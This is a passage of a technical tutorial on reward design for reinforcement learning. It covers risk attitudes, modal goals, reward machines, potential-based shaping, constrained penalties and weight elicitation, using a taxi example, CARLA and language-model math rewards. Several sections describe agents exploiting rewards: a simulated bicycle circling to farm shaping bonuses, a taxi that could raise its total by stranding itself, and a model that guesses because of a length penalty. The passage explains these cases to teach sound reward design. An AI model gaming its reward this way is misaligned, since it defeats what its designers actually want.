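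To see why, suppose the example has three kinds of step, which give returns of 0, 5 and 11 when repeated forever. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, a sequence of 0-steps and 11-steps can split the total discounted weight in any proportion, much as a string of binary digits can represent any fraction. If 5/11 of the weight falls on the 11-steps, the return is exactly 5, which ties with repeating the 5-step. The second reward must preserve this tie. If it also gives 0 and 11 to the two extreme trajectories, it must give 5 to the mixed sequence and therefore to the repeated 5-step, so the designer cannot raise that value above 5.5.

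The theorem needs some limit on the discount factor, though Skalse and Abate leave open whether that limit has to be 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.1, the first step on which two of these trajectories differ determines which is better, regardless of later steps. A second reward can then raise the middle return from 5 to 6 without changing the order of any trajectories, and a certain return of 6 is better than the gamble. This helps little in practice because discount factors are typically at least 0.9.

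The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including ones that a particular environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state determines the history, and a Markov reward can express any attitude to risk. Skalse and Abate consider this a poor solution, because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the reward would stop working in a different one.

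### Adding the running total

A cautious agent's best choice can depend on what it has already earned. Suppose its utility is the square root of its total earnings. If it has earned nothing so far, it should take the sure 5. If it has already earned 100, the sure 5 adds about 0.247 to its utility and the gamble adds about 0.268 on average, so it should gamble. No policy that ignores past earnings chooses correctly in both cases.

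As with the gambler's winnings, the remedy is to put the running total $c$ in the state and reward each change in utility, $f(c_{\text{new}}) - f(c_{\text{old}})$. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* proves that, for tasks of limited length without discounting, this works for essentially any goal that maximizes the average utility of the total. With discounting, the utility function must also satisfy

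$$f(\gamma c) = \alpha f(c) + (1-\alpha)f(0)$$

for some number $\alpha$, so that shrinking every total by the same factor doesn't change the agent's preferences. The square root meets this condition, but an exponential utility doesn't. The same paper reports that one trained agent, which received the running total as an input, could reach any of a range of requested scores in the video game Pong.

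Some kinds of caution cannot be expressed as a reward, however much the state records. Conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure, averages the worst outcomes, for example the worst half. By this measure, a sure 0 is better than an even chance of −1 or 2, because the worst half of the first option averages 0 and that of the second averages −1. Now suppose that, whichever option is chosen, a fair coin toss decides whether it is replaced with a sure 2. The worst half of the first option still averages 0, but the worst half of the second contains −1 and 2 in equal parts and averages 0.5. The preference has reversed, which violates the independence axiom, so no reward can reproduce the ranking. An algorithm can still find the best policy under this measure by choosing a suitable starting total and maximizing an expected utility.

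The difference between making the right policy optimal and ranking all policies correctly also matters in an example from Bowling and colleagues. An agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its goal is the average total minus a penalty for variance. If the penalty is three times the variance, always choosing 1 scores 0.75, while choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a steady total of 1 and scores 1. Bowling and colleagues say that this goal violates their fifth axiom and that enlarging the state solves the problem. A larger state allows a reward that makes the steady policy optimal, but not one that reproduces the goal's full ranking of policies. Under this goal, a sure 2 ranks above a sure 1, but an even chance of 1 or 2 ranks below a sure 1, which also violates independence. Since that gamble never yields less than 1, the example seems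 to count against variance penalties more than against the reward hypothesis.

### Staying able to return

The goal "You should always be able to return to the start state" only requires the agent to keep a return possible. An electric taxi that starts at its depot can meet this goal without ever going back, provided it always has enough charge to get there. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. A modal reward depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next states.

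An ordinary reward is enough if the designer knows the town completely. The designer can work out which combinations of location and battery level still allow the taxi to reach the depot, and subtract 1 whenever it enters any other state. Suppose a taxi at the airport with 20% charge can reach the depot only by using a charger on the way. If that charger closes, the taxi is stranded, but the reward still has no penalty for entering that state.

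Skalse and Abate prove that every modal reward has an equivalent ordinary reward in each given environment, but that no single ordinary reward is equivalent to it in all environments unless the modal reward is trivial. A modal reward is trivial if some ordinary reward already gives the right ranking everywhere, so the second result follows almost directly from the definition. The more substantial claim is that designers need modal goals in environments they don't know, because listing the safe states by hand requires knowledge that reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary. Modal goals might also make agents more robust. If a simulator underestimates some danger, an agent that learned to avoid states close to an accident has a safety margin that an agent trained only to avoid accidents lacks.

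Adding history to the state doesn't solve this problem. Two taxis in different towns can have had identical rides even though only one can still get home. Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences among histories, so a modal goal, which depends on what remains possible, isn't a goal in their sense. Pitis objects to starting from histories partly because people often judge what happened by what could have happened.

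A defender of the reward hypothesis could instead change the environment so that a dispatcher recalls the taxi at random moments, and penalize the taxi for not returning within an hour. An ordinary reward can then favor staying within reach of the depot in any town, as long as the state records the recall and the time since. But this reward measures how often the taxi fails to return when recalled, which isn't quite the same as whether it could always return.

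Skalse and Abate also outline a learning method, which they haven't tested. The agent learns a separate value function for getting back to the start, and the method multiplies the main reward by a number that is 0 when return is impossible and rises toward 1 as return becomes easier. To penalize danger, the agent learns the value of reaching an unsafe state, with a discount factor of about 0.7, and the method subtracts that value from the reward. The penalty is 1 if the agent could enter an unsafe state on the next step, 0.24 if it would need five steps and 0.04 if it would need ten.

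The multiplication is risky when the main reward is negative. A taxi that gets −1 per minute would get 0 per minute once it was stranded, so it could increase its total reward by stranding itself. A separate penalty for becoming stranded would avoid this.

### Reward machines

For many tasks, the agent needs to remember only how far it has got. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) represents this progress as a finite set of stages, with rules for which events move the agent between stages and what reward it gets in each. In the paper's example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. Picking up coffee moves the robot from the "no coffee" stage to the "has coffee" stage, and reaching the office at that stage earns a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. The reward isn't Markov if the state is only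 the robot's location, but adding the stage to the state makes it Markov.

The taxi that should charge exactly once needs three stages: not yet charged, charged once, and charged more than once. A designer can draw these stages without listing any histories. The agent can also use them, for example to work out what reward the same movement would have earned at a different stage. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that such methods helped agents learn from less experience.

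An ordinary reward machine has a finite number of stages, so it can't keep an unlimited count, such as the number of visits to a place. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a memory in which the agent can directly reach only the latest entries. It also discusses machines with counters, which match the power of a general-purpose computer once they have two. Ordinary machines can't represent noisy rewards either, because the rewards they produce are fixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) addresses this limit. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds the machines from task descriptions in everyday language. All these versions need a reliable way to detect the events they track, for example by checking whether the robot is holding coffee.

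Adding memory to a reward doesn't let it express everything that other methods can. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying goals by the policy rankings they can produce. Three of these are reward machines, formulas of temporal logic (built from terms such as "always" and "eventually") and nonlinear functions of a Markov return. Between any two of them, each can express some tasks that the other can't. Subramani and colleagues argue that no method is both highly expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. Their comparison includes only policies that depend on the environment's current state alone, so a reward machine can keep track of past events but the agent can't.

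### What a larger state costs

Storing the whole history is rarely practical, so someone has to find a short summary that keeps everything relevant to the goal.

If the summary includes past rewards, the agent must keep receiving rewards after training, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* points out. This is easy in a video game, but a robot that folds clothes may get its training rewards from thermal cameras and motion-capture equipment that its eventual owner won't have.

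A model can predict the missing rewards, but its predictions can mislead the agent. Suppose chance first gives an agent 4 points on one of two objectives, and the agent then chooses which objective gets another 4. Its goal is to maximize the lower total. If it knows the first result, it always ends with 4 on each. A model trained on past cases would predict the average, 2 points on each, so the agent would choose wrongly half the time and its lower total would average only 2. If another route guarantees 3 points on each objective, an agent that won't see its rewards should take it. Designers who expect to rely on predicted rewards should therefore use them during training too.

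### Does a larger state save the hypothesis?

Sutton's statement of the reward hypothesis doesn't mention states or Markov rewards. A reward that depends on a clock or a running total is still a single number that the agent receives, so the procrastinator and square-root utility examples don't contradict his claim that a suitable reward exists. For goals like these, adding the clock or total to the state is a fair defense of the hypothesis. It also matches practice, since engineers usually decide what the state contains.

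Pitis's theorem shows that a designer cannot always write a goal as a reward on the environment's existing state, even when every component is Markov and every preference behind the components is rational. It therefore refutes a stronger version of the reward hypothesis that people often have in mind.

The defense fails for the average of the worst outcomes and for staying able to return. To reject the average of the worst outcomes as a goal, a defender has to argue that it is irrational because it violates independence. That argument is plausible against the variance penalty, but less so when an operator has thought it through and still cares most about the worst days. For staying able to return, the defender can exclude modal goals by definition, as Bowling and colleagues' framework does, or replace them with something close, such as random recalls. The designer then has to check whether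 the replacement is close enough.

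## What a reward component is for: objectives, proxies, hints and limits

An operator who penalizes a taxi for missing random recalls uses the recalls as a proxy for whether the taxi could still get home, which the reward can't measure directly. Many components of real rewards are proxies like this, and others exist only to speed up learning. The distinction affects how a designer sets weights, because electricity has a price that its weight can follow and "driving toward the destination" does not.

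### Five roles and a test for each

Roy sorts components into shaping rewards, which guide the agent toward a goal it would rarely reach by chance, auxiliary tasks, which help its neural network learn, and competing objectives, such as reaching a destination and not hitting anything. The group of competing objectives is too broad. It mixes things people value with measurements that merely tend to accompany them. Roy also treats limits as one way of handling several objectives, although designers often write a limit as an ordinary penalty. Splitting that group gives five roles:

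| Role | Taxi example | Test (the answer is yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Electricity used | Would an improvement be welcome even if nothing else changed? |
| Proxy | Hard brakes, as a sign of discomfort | Would an improvement be worthless if the thing it stands for stayed the same? |
| Hint | A bonus for each minute of driving toward the destination | Could the designer delete it if the agent already drove perfectly? |
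| Limit | Battery charge of at least 10% on arrival | Does improvement stop mattering past a threshold? |
| Auxiliary signal | Predicting the distance to the car ahead | Does calculating it require the network's predictions as well as a record of the ride? |

In the perfect-driver test, we delete a component from the reward of a taxi that already drives perfectly and consider what it would learn if training continued. It would gradually learn to waste power if we deleted the electricity component, but its best route would still be the best if we deleted the bonus for driving toward the destination. Deleting a proxy or a limit would also change what the taxi learns, so we need other tests to distinguish them from objectives.

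In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) separate objectives from hints by looking at trade-offs. A car that burns extra fuel to avoid a crash trades some fuel economy for safety. Both are objectives, and the outcome is better overall. But if a car stays in its lane beside an erratic pedestrian to avoid a lane-change penalty, it gives up safety to satisfy a hint. By this standard, they were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed used shaping, which means adding such hints to the reward.

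The same formula can have different roles in different tasks. Knox and colleagues were unsure how to classify a penalty for straying from the center of the lane, because the agent in that case was a module that only had to follow a lane chosen elsewhere. They were also unsure about a bonus for using the rightmost free lane, because doing so is customary in some US states and legally required in others.

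### Going in circles

Suppose the destination is 10 steps away and the reward is 1 for each step toward it and 0 for any other step. Going straight there earns 10, while stepping forward and back for 100 steps earns 50. Knox uses a reward like this on a grid in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* and points out that the agent can do best by never arriving, because its task has become to approach the goal as many times as possible.

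One repair is to give 0 for a step toward the goal and −1 for any other. The agent then gains nothing by circling, but the designer is still rewarding a method, so the reward will be wrong if the goal moves or if the designer was mistaken about which steps lead there. A reward of −1 for every step until arrival, like the taxi's −1 per minute, avoids both problems. Like Sutton and Barto, Knox advises rewarding outcomes rather than methods.

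But an untrained agent may take very long to learn anything from a reward that follows that advice, as Roy pointed out about rewards given only on arrival. Hints are tempting for this reason, but they have had unintended effects since the early days of the field. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

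### A hint that cancels out

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the usual reward plus

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back again costs it. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

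$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes. For an episode of $N$ steps with original return $U$, the shaped return is

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, the average of $-\Phi(s_0)$ over starting states. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ goes to 0 if $\gamma < 1$ and the potentials are bounded.

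The shift preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. So a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper.

Klassen's bicycle example has a reward of −1 per step and a naive bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. Applied to a goal 10 steps away, with no discounting and a potential of −3 for each step still to go, the totals are:

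| Reward | Straight to the goal | Forward and back for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | −10 | −100 |
| With 3 added for each step toward the goal | 20 | 50 |
| With the potential-based bonus | 20 | −70 |

The naive bonus makes circling the better plan. The potential-based bonus adds 30 to both totals, so the gap between them stays at 90.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that an added reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to use another kind of hint without changing the best policy, but has to justify it each time.

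### The potential at the end

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows what happens when the final state's potential isn't 0. An agent in a state with potential 0 can end the episode in two ways. One ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the bonus, the endings are worth $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so at any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent chooses the ending with a reward of 0.

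The fix is to count the potential as 0 in whatever state an episode stops, including when time runs out. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without stopping. Dropping the bonus on the final step, as Grześ had once proposed, isn't enough, because the sum then ends at the potential of the second-to-last state, which can skew the total just as much.

Under this rule, the agent that steps forward and back until time runs out gets 27 points on its last step, even though it never reaches the goal. Before that step it is 9 steps from the goal, at a potential of −27, and its potential then jumps to 0. This only brings its total bonus to 30 points, the same as for the agent that went straight to the goal.

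Discounting produces a similar oddity. At a potential of −10 and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stands still gets a bonus of $0.99 \times (-10) + 10 = 0.1$ per step. If it stands there forever, the discounted sum of those bonuses is 10, the same as for walking to the goal.

### Why a hint that changes nothing can still help

A potential-based bonus adds the same total to every policy's return, so its only benefit is earlier feedback. The agent gets some on its first step instead of waiting until it first reaches the goal.

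The ideal potential of a state is the best expected return the agent can get from it. Klassen explains that with this potential, the best shaped return from every state is 0. The best actions then have an expected shaped reward of 0 and all others a negative one, so the agent can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train anything, but a rough estimate can be used instead. On a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential.

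Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why this is safe. Many algorithms store a Q-value for each action, which estimates the return that the action leads to. A learner that starts with Q-values taken from the potential makes the same updates as one that starts without them and receives the bonus. The potential is therefore a first guess, which experience corrects. A terrible potential can still slow learning and waste exploration, although the best policy stays the same (Brown University course slides, 2024). That guarantee is less reassuring for a robot whose training stops long before it finds the best policy.

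The evidence on whether potential-based shaping speeds up learning is mixed. Roy reports that it has greatly accelerated learning, but *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot, found only marginal gains in speed. The paper also found that the potential-based terms tolerated changes of scale much better, which may be more useful to an engineer who has to tune a dozen weights.

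Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for things like reaching unfamiliar states, are also hints, but they are harder to make safe. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) observe in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that these bonuses often accidentally change which policy is best. Earlier potential-based methods didn't apply to many of them because the bonuses are often complex functions that change during training.

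Knox recommends, for any kind of hint, writing the true reward first, keeping the shaping separate and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return stays flat, the agent is only getting better at earning the shaping reward.

### Signals for the network

An auxiliary task gives the agent's neural network something extra to learn, usually a prediction. Roy writes the training objective as

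$$J_{\text{tot}}(\pi) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k} \lambda_k L_k(\pi)$$

where $L_k$ is the error on task $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is its weight. It looks like a composite reward, but the taxi doesn't collect anything for predicting the distance to the car ahead. The prediction shares the network's early layers with the policy, so practice at judging distances can improve the features that the policy uses, even on rides where the reward is always 0. In one experiment that Roy describes, an agent that had to predict depth did significantly better than one that received a depth map as an extra input. Too large a $\lambda_k$ can still pull the network away from its main task, and some methods lower it automatically when that happens.

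The word "auxiliary" has another meaning in robotics. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026) use it for reward terms such as energy use and smooth motion, which are objectives or proxies in the table above. They put hints in the "base" reward, along with the task. Their method trains on the base reward until progress levels off, then phases in the auxiliary terms. On four simulated manipulation tasks, with a weight of 0.25 on the auxiliary terms, this raised the success rate from 62.1% to 97.6%. Even a component that is a good objective can interfere with learning. For example, a robot penalized for every movement from the start may learn to save energy by keeping still.

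### A fixed penalty or an enforced limit

Suppose the operator wants the taxi to average at most 2 hard brakes per ride. The usual approach is to subtract a fixed penalty for each brake, train the taxi, count the brakes and try again with another penalty. Constrained training takes the limit itself as an input and adjusts the penalty along the way, as Szepesvári proposed. The penalty per brake is a multiplier $\lambda$, which usually starts at 0 and follows the rule

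$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{average brakes} - 2)\big)$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.5, an average of 4 brakes raises the multiplier by 1. If the average then falls to 1, the multiplier drops by 0.5, which gives time more weight relative to braking. Setting $\eta$ to 0 restores the fixed penalty.

Sometimes no fixed penalty produces the policy the operator wants, as in the solar-powered taxi example. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are a poor default for non-negotiable requirements even when a suitable value exists, because finding it takes repeated training runs. In one example, a neural network needed at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding a penalty that closely met this target took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet it in one.

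Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none produced an average of 70%. The 14 smallest gave 54% or less, and the other six gave 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier instead, 15 runs reached the target. Accuracy was 84% at the target, compared with 74% for the closest penalty that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a good penalty. These were also classification problems, where the training data doesn't depend on what the model does. In reinforcement learning, the brakes per ride change with the policy and are noisier to measure, so the multiplier may be harder to tune.

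Their other argument is about accountability. A finished taxi either meets the limit of "at most 2 hard brakes" or doesn't, and anyone who changes the limit to 3 has visibly relaxed the requirement. Lowering the penalty for hard braking from 4 to 3 also relaxes it, but looks like routine tuning.

Constrained training also has problems. Damping oscillations like those Szepesvári saw adds more settings to tune. A policy that meets the limit on the training roads may violate it on others, though a penalty offers no better guarantee. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps growing, which the designer can at least notice.

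For a safety requirement, the choice depends on what sort of requirement it is:

- A fixed penalty suits harm that comes in degrees and has no natural threshold. Slightly rougher braking is slightly worse, and passengers would accept some of it to save ten minutes.
- An adjusted multiplier suits a stated threshold on something frequent enough to measure during training, such as hard brakes per ride. It enforces an average, so individual rides can exceed the limit, and the taxi will break it while the multiplier is still rising.
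- A rule that must hold at every moment, such as a top speed, is better built into the controls. A speed limiter works from the first minute of training, whatever the taxi has learned.

Fatal crashes fit none of these well. If the limit is one crash per million kilometers, a taxi that trains for 10,000 kilometers would usually record none, so the multiplier would stay at 0. The designer could limit near misses instead, but those are a proxy. A limit alone would also provide no incentive to reduce crashes below one per million kilometers, so the reward should still include a penalty for each crash.

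### One driving reward, sorted by role

CARLA, a driving simulator from 2017, came with a reward of five terms, which Knox and colleagues list in full. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort driving rewards by subject into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and set aside terms that serve only to improve learning. CARLA's terms fall under three of those subjects:

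| Change since the last step in | Weight | Subject | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered along the route (meters) | 1 | Progress | Proxy for arriving |
| Speed (km/h) | 0.05 | Progress | Hint |
| Collision damage (0 to 1) | −0.00002 | Safety | Objective |
| Share of the car on the sidewalk | −2 | Traffic rules | Limit |
| Share of the car in the opposite lane | −2 | Traffic rules | Limit or hint |

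Because every term is a change, the terms telescope too. Without discounting, the speed term adds up to 0.05 times the car's net change in speed. If the car starts and finishes at rest, the total is 0, as it should be for a hint. But the episode ends when the car reaches the goal, even if it is still moving, so arriving at 40 km/h earns 2 extra points, as much as driving 2 meters. This is the problem Grześ described, where the potential isn't 0 at the end of the episode.

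Because the sidewalk penalty telescopes, it doesn't deter the car from driving along the sidewalk. The car loses 2 points when it moves fully onto the sidewalk and regains them when it leaves, so without discounting it incurs no net penalty if it gets off before the episode ends. Discounting restores part of the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, which the simulator's first author thinks they used, and steps of a tenth of a second, ten seconds on the sidewalk leads to a net penalty of about 1.3 points. To set a real limit, a designer would have to penalize every moment on the sidewalk or cap the total time there.

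Damage is the only term that measures something people object to in itself, and a complete wreck subtracts just 0.00002. The main deterrent to collisions is that they end the episode, so the car loses the points it could have earned on the remaining road. This deterrent isn't a reward component, and it weakens as the car nears its destination.

It is debatable whether a penalty for driving in the opposite lane is shaping or a limit. Knox and colleagues count it as shaping, since a good driver crosses the line to get around a parked van. Where the law forbids crossing, the penalty is a limit.

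Sorting reward components by subject, as Abouelazm and colleagues do, makes it easier to notice what a reward leaves out. CARLA's reward, for example, has no comfort term. But components under the same subject can have different roles. Under safety, a collision penalty measures harm, while a penalty for a short time to collision (the time until impact if nobody changes course) measures risk. Under progress, the reward for overtaking used in some papers is a hint. Under comfort, a penalty for hard braking is a proxy that works against safety when a child runs into the road.

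### Correctness, format and length

Rewards for training language models on mathematics problems often combine a score for the right answer, a score for putting it in a required format, and a penalty for length. Each component's role depends on who will use the output.

The objective is correctness, but the reward component is usually a proxy that checks only whether the final answer matches a reference. A model that reaches the right number through faulty algebra still gets the full reward. This hardly matters if people want only the number, but it is a serious problem if they want a proof.

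A format requirement is a limit when another program has to read the output, because the program either can read it or can't. A gate then fits better than a weight, as in the reward for process models that gave every invalid output the same fixed score. If the format only helps the grading code find the answer, the component is closer to a hint, because a person reading a perfect solution wouldn't need the format.

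Length can be an objective, since every token (a word or piece of a word) takes computing time. It can also be a proxy for clarity, or a limit set by the space available. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and each token subtracts 0.001. If a problem takes 1,200 tokens to solve, solving it scores −0.2, while a wrong guess of 10 tokens scores −0.01, so the model does better by guessing. If the designer only wanted to keep answers under 2,000 tokens, replacing the penalty with a limit at that length would have let the model solve the problem.

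## Choosing components and setting their weights

With the length penalty of 0.001 per token, the reward for a correct answer offsets the penalty for 1,000 tokens. A designer who picks 0.001 because it looks small may never have considered whether that trade-off is sensible. Every pair of weights in a weighted sum sets a similar trade-off.

### Weights as exchange rates

With its original weights of 1 per minute, 0.5 per kWh and 4 per hard brake, the taxi should accept a delay of up to 4 minutes to avoid one hard brake, if the delay uses no extra electricity. Passengers can judge that trade without knowing anything about reinforcement learning, but they would need to know the units to judge whether 4 is a good weight.

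If the taxi's log switches from minutes to seconds, the designer has to divide the weight on time by 60. If the weight stays at 1, route A scores $-(1800 + 3 + 8) = -1811$ and route B scores $-(1440 + 4 + 16) = -1460$. B now scores higher because avoiding a hard brake has become worth only 4 seconds.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, so only the ratios between the weights matter. With three components, there are two ratios to choose. The overall size of the weights also matters if training includes a penalty of fixed strength, such as one for drifting away from a reference policy. Doubling the weights then halves the penalty relative to the reward.

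*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) trains a language model to write programs with a reward of 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × code quality. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and correctness is the share of tests the program passes. A program that fails every test but has perfect format and quality gets a reward of 0.7, while one that passes every test with perfect format and a quality score of 0.3 gets 0.65. Few programmers would rank the failing program higher. Such cases may be rare in practice, but the formula allows them.

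Overlapping components change the exchange rate without changing any weight. Suppose the operator adds a sensor that counts jolts and subtracts 4 points for each one, and every hard brake causes a jolt. A hard brake now loses 8 points. With a weight of 2 on time, B previously beat A, −68 to −71, but the jolt penalty puts A ahead, −79 to −84.

### From stated aims to measurable components

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, by Di Yang Shi and Bradley Knox, sets out a procedure for people who aren't experts in reinforcement learning. The designer lists everything the task should achieve and asks why each item matters. For a driving task, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time, while "avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" both save money. "Drive safely" matters because it reduces collisions, and "drive smoothly" because it reduces discomfort.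 Identifying these underlying reasons prevents some double counting, since separate penalties for traffic and construction would count the same lost time twice.

The next step is to find measurable outcomes, such as trip duration in seconds, cost in dollars and a passenger satisfaction score. Shi and Knox suggest measuring collisions by peak acceleration or jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes). This is debatable because a car that hits a cyclist may slow down less sharply than one that brakes hard to avoid the cyclist. If an agent could game a measure, they recommend adding different ones until the agent can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wanted.

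This usually produces more measures than anyone wants to collect. To choose among them, the designer draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects and gives each variable a cost. A selection covers a variable if it includes that variable or covers all of its direct causes. The designer looks for the selection that covers every required outcome at the lowest total cost.

Suppose hard brakes and potholes both cause discomfort, and hard brakes also wear out the brake pads. The reward must account for discomfort and wear. Logging hard brakes costs 1 unit, inspecting the pads costs 3 units, surveying passengers about discomfort costs 5 units, and mapping potholes costs 6 units.

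| Selection | Cost | Covers discomfort and wear? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard brakes | 1 | No, because potholes also cause discomfort |
| Hard brakes and survey | 6 | Yes |
| Hard brakes and potholes | 7 | Yes |
| Survey and inspections | 8 | Yes |

Shi and Knox prove that a selection covers everything exactly when it blocks every path from a root cause to a required outcome, so finding the lowest-cost selection is a minimum-cut problem. If water flowed along the arrows through pipes whose capacities were the variables' costs, the most that could get through would equal the cost of that selection, by the max-flow min-cut theorem. Standard algorithms find both the maximum flow and the lowest-cost selection quickly. In the example, the flow and the cost are both 6.

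Even the cheapest selection can include components that overlap. Here, a hard brake also lowers the survey score, so the separate weight on hard brakes should reflect only the wear they cause.

More seriously, the method treats causes as full substitutes for their effects. In one of the paper's examples, trip time and collisions influence each other. The graph can't contain loops, so Shi and Knox keep the arrow from trip time to collisions and drop the reverse one. If the graph showed no other cause of collisions, the method would use trip time in place of collisions, and the reward would have no collision penalty. A designer can add causes such as weather and other drivers, but would then have to know and measure all of them. Even then, those measurements wouldn't show which of two taxis driving at the same speed on the same icy road crashed.

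Replacing an outcome with its causes also comes closer to rewarding the agent for its methods, which Knox advises against elsewhere. For example, a taxi that swerves to avoid braking hard can make its passengers just as uncomfortable, but the graph left out swerving as a cause of discomfort.

### Fitting weights to answers

Designers often set weights by hand and adjust them by trial and error, but people find it hard to judge a reward by reading it. In a user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 55% of the participants who saw only the reward functions did no better than chance at choosing the ones that would improve the agent. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants who tuned a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft chose widely varying weights, especially for distance, tilt, crashes and safe landings.

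An alternative is to ask people which outcomes they prefer and work out the weights from their answers. Let $t$, $e$ and $b$ again be the costs of a minute, a kWh and a hard brake. A preference for route A over route B implies $e + b > 3t$, as before, because A's total cost must be lower:

$$30t + 6e + 2b < 24t + 8e + 4b, \quad \text{so} \quad 6t < 2e + 2b$$

Only ratios matter, so the designer can set $t = 1$ and treat each possible pair $(e, b)$ as a point on a map. Each answer draws a straight line across the map and rules out everything on one side. Suppose $e$ could initially be anything from 0 to 4 and $b$ anything from 0 to 8:

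| Passenger's answer | What it implies | Area left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 32 |
| Prefers A to B | $e + b > 3$ | 27.5 |
| Would ride 3 minutes longer to avoid one hard brake | $b > 3$ | 20 |
| Wouldn't ride 5 minutes longer to avoid one hard brake | $b < 5$ | 8 |
| Wouldn't ride 1 minute longer to save 1 kWh | $e < 1$ | 2 |

The original weights, $e = 0.5$ and $b = 4$, are still possible. But the slow 38-minute ride with no hard brakes beats A only if $e + 2b > 8$, which is true for some of the remaining weights and false for others, so a designer might ask about that comparison next.

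The first question removed only 14% of the area, because most of the possible weights already favored A. Shi and Knox get more from each question by inventing rides to compare, which lets them cut the remaining region near its center. The number of questions they need is at most proportional to

$$n \log \kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{nR}{\epsilon}$$

where $n$ is the number of components, $R$ is the radius of the initial region and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. With $n = 3$, $R = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, $n \log_2 \kappa$ is about 25. Demanding ten times the precision raises it only to 35, while doubling the number of components raises it to 55. The actual number of questions is some constant times these figures.

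Shi and Knox offer a method and mathematical guarantees, but no experiments or user study. The guarantees assume that the person values outcomes linearly and answers every question correctly. A linear reward can't represent the preferences of a passenger who forgives the first hard brake unless the designer adds a component that counts only later brakes.

### Can people answer the questions?

Shi and Knox's method guarantees that answers never conflict by never asking anything that earlier answers have settled, so it also can't detect a mistake. If avoiding a hard brake is worth 4 extra minutes to the passenger, but they wrongly say they would ride 5 minutes longer, the method discards the true value. Every later question concerns values above 5, so correct answers can only bring the estimate back down toward 5.

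Mistakes are likely, because questions that divide the possibilities evenly can be very hard to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that needs to know how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second is equally likely, halving the range means asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, and nobody can tell those speeds apart.

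They model people as choosing between two options at odds of $e^{d}$ to 1, where $d$ is the difference in score. With the taxi's original weights, a passenger would correctly choose A over B 95% of the time, because the gap is 3 points. Between A and the slow ride, which is better by only 0.5 points, they would choose correctly just 62% of the time. (The overall size of the weights matters in this model, since larger weights represent a more consistent person.)

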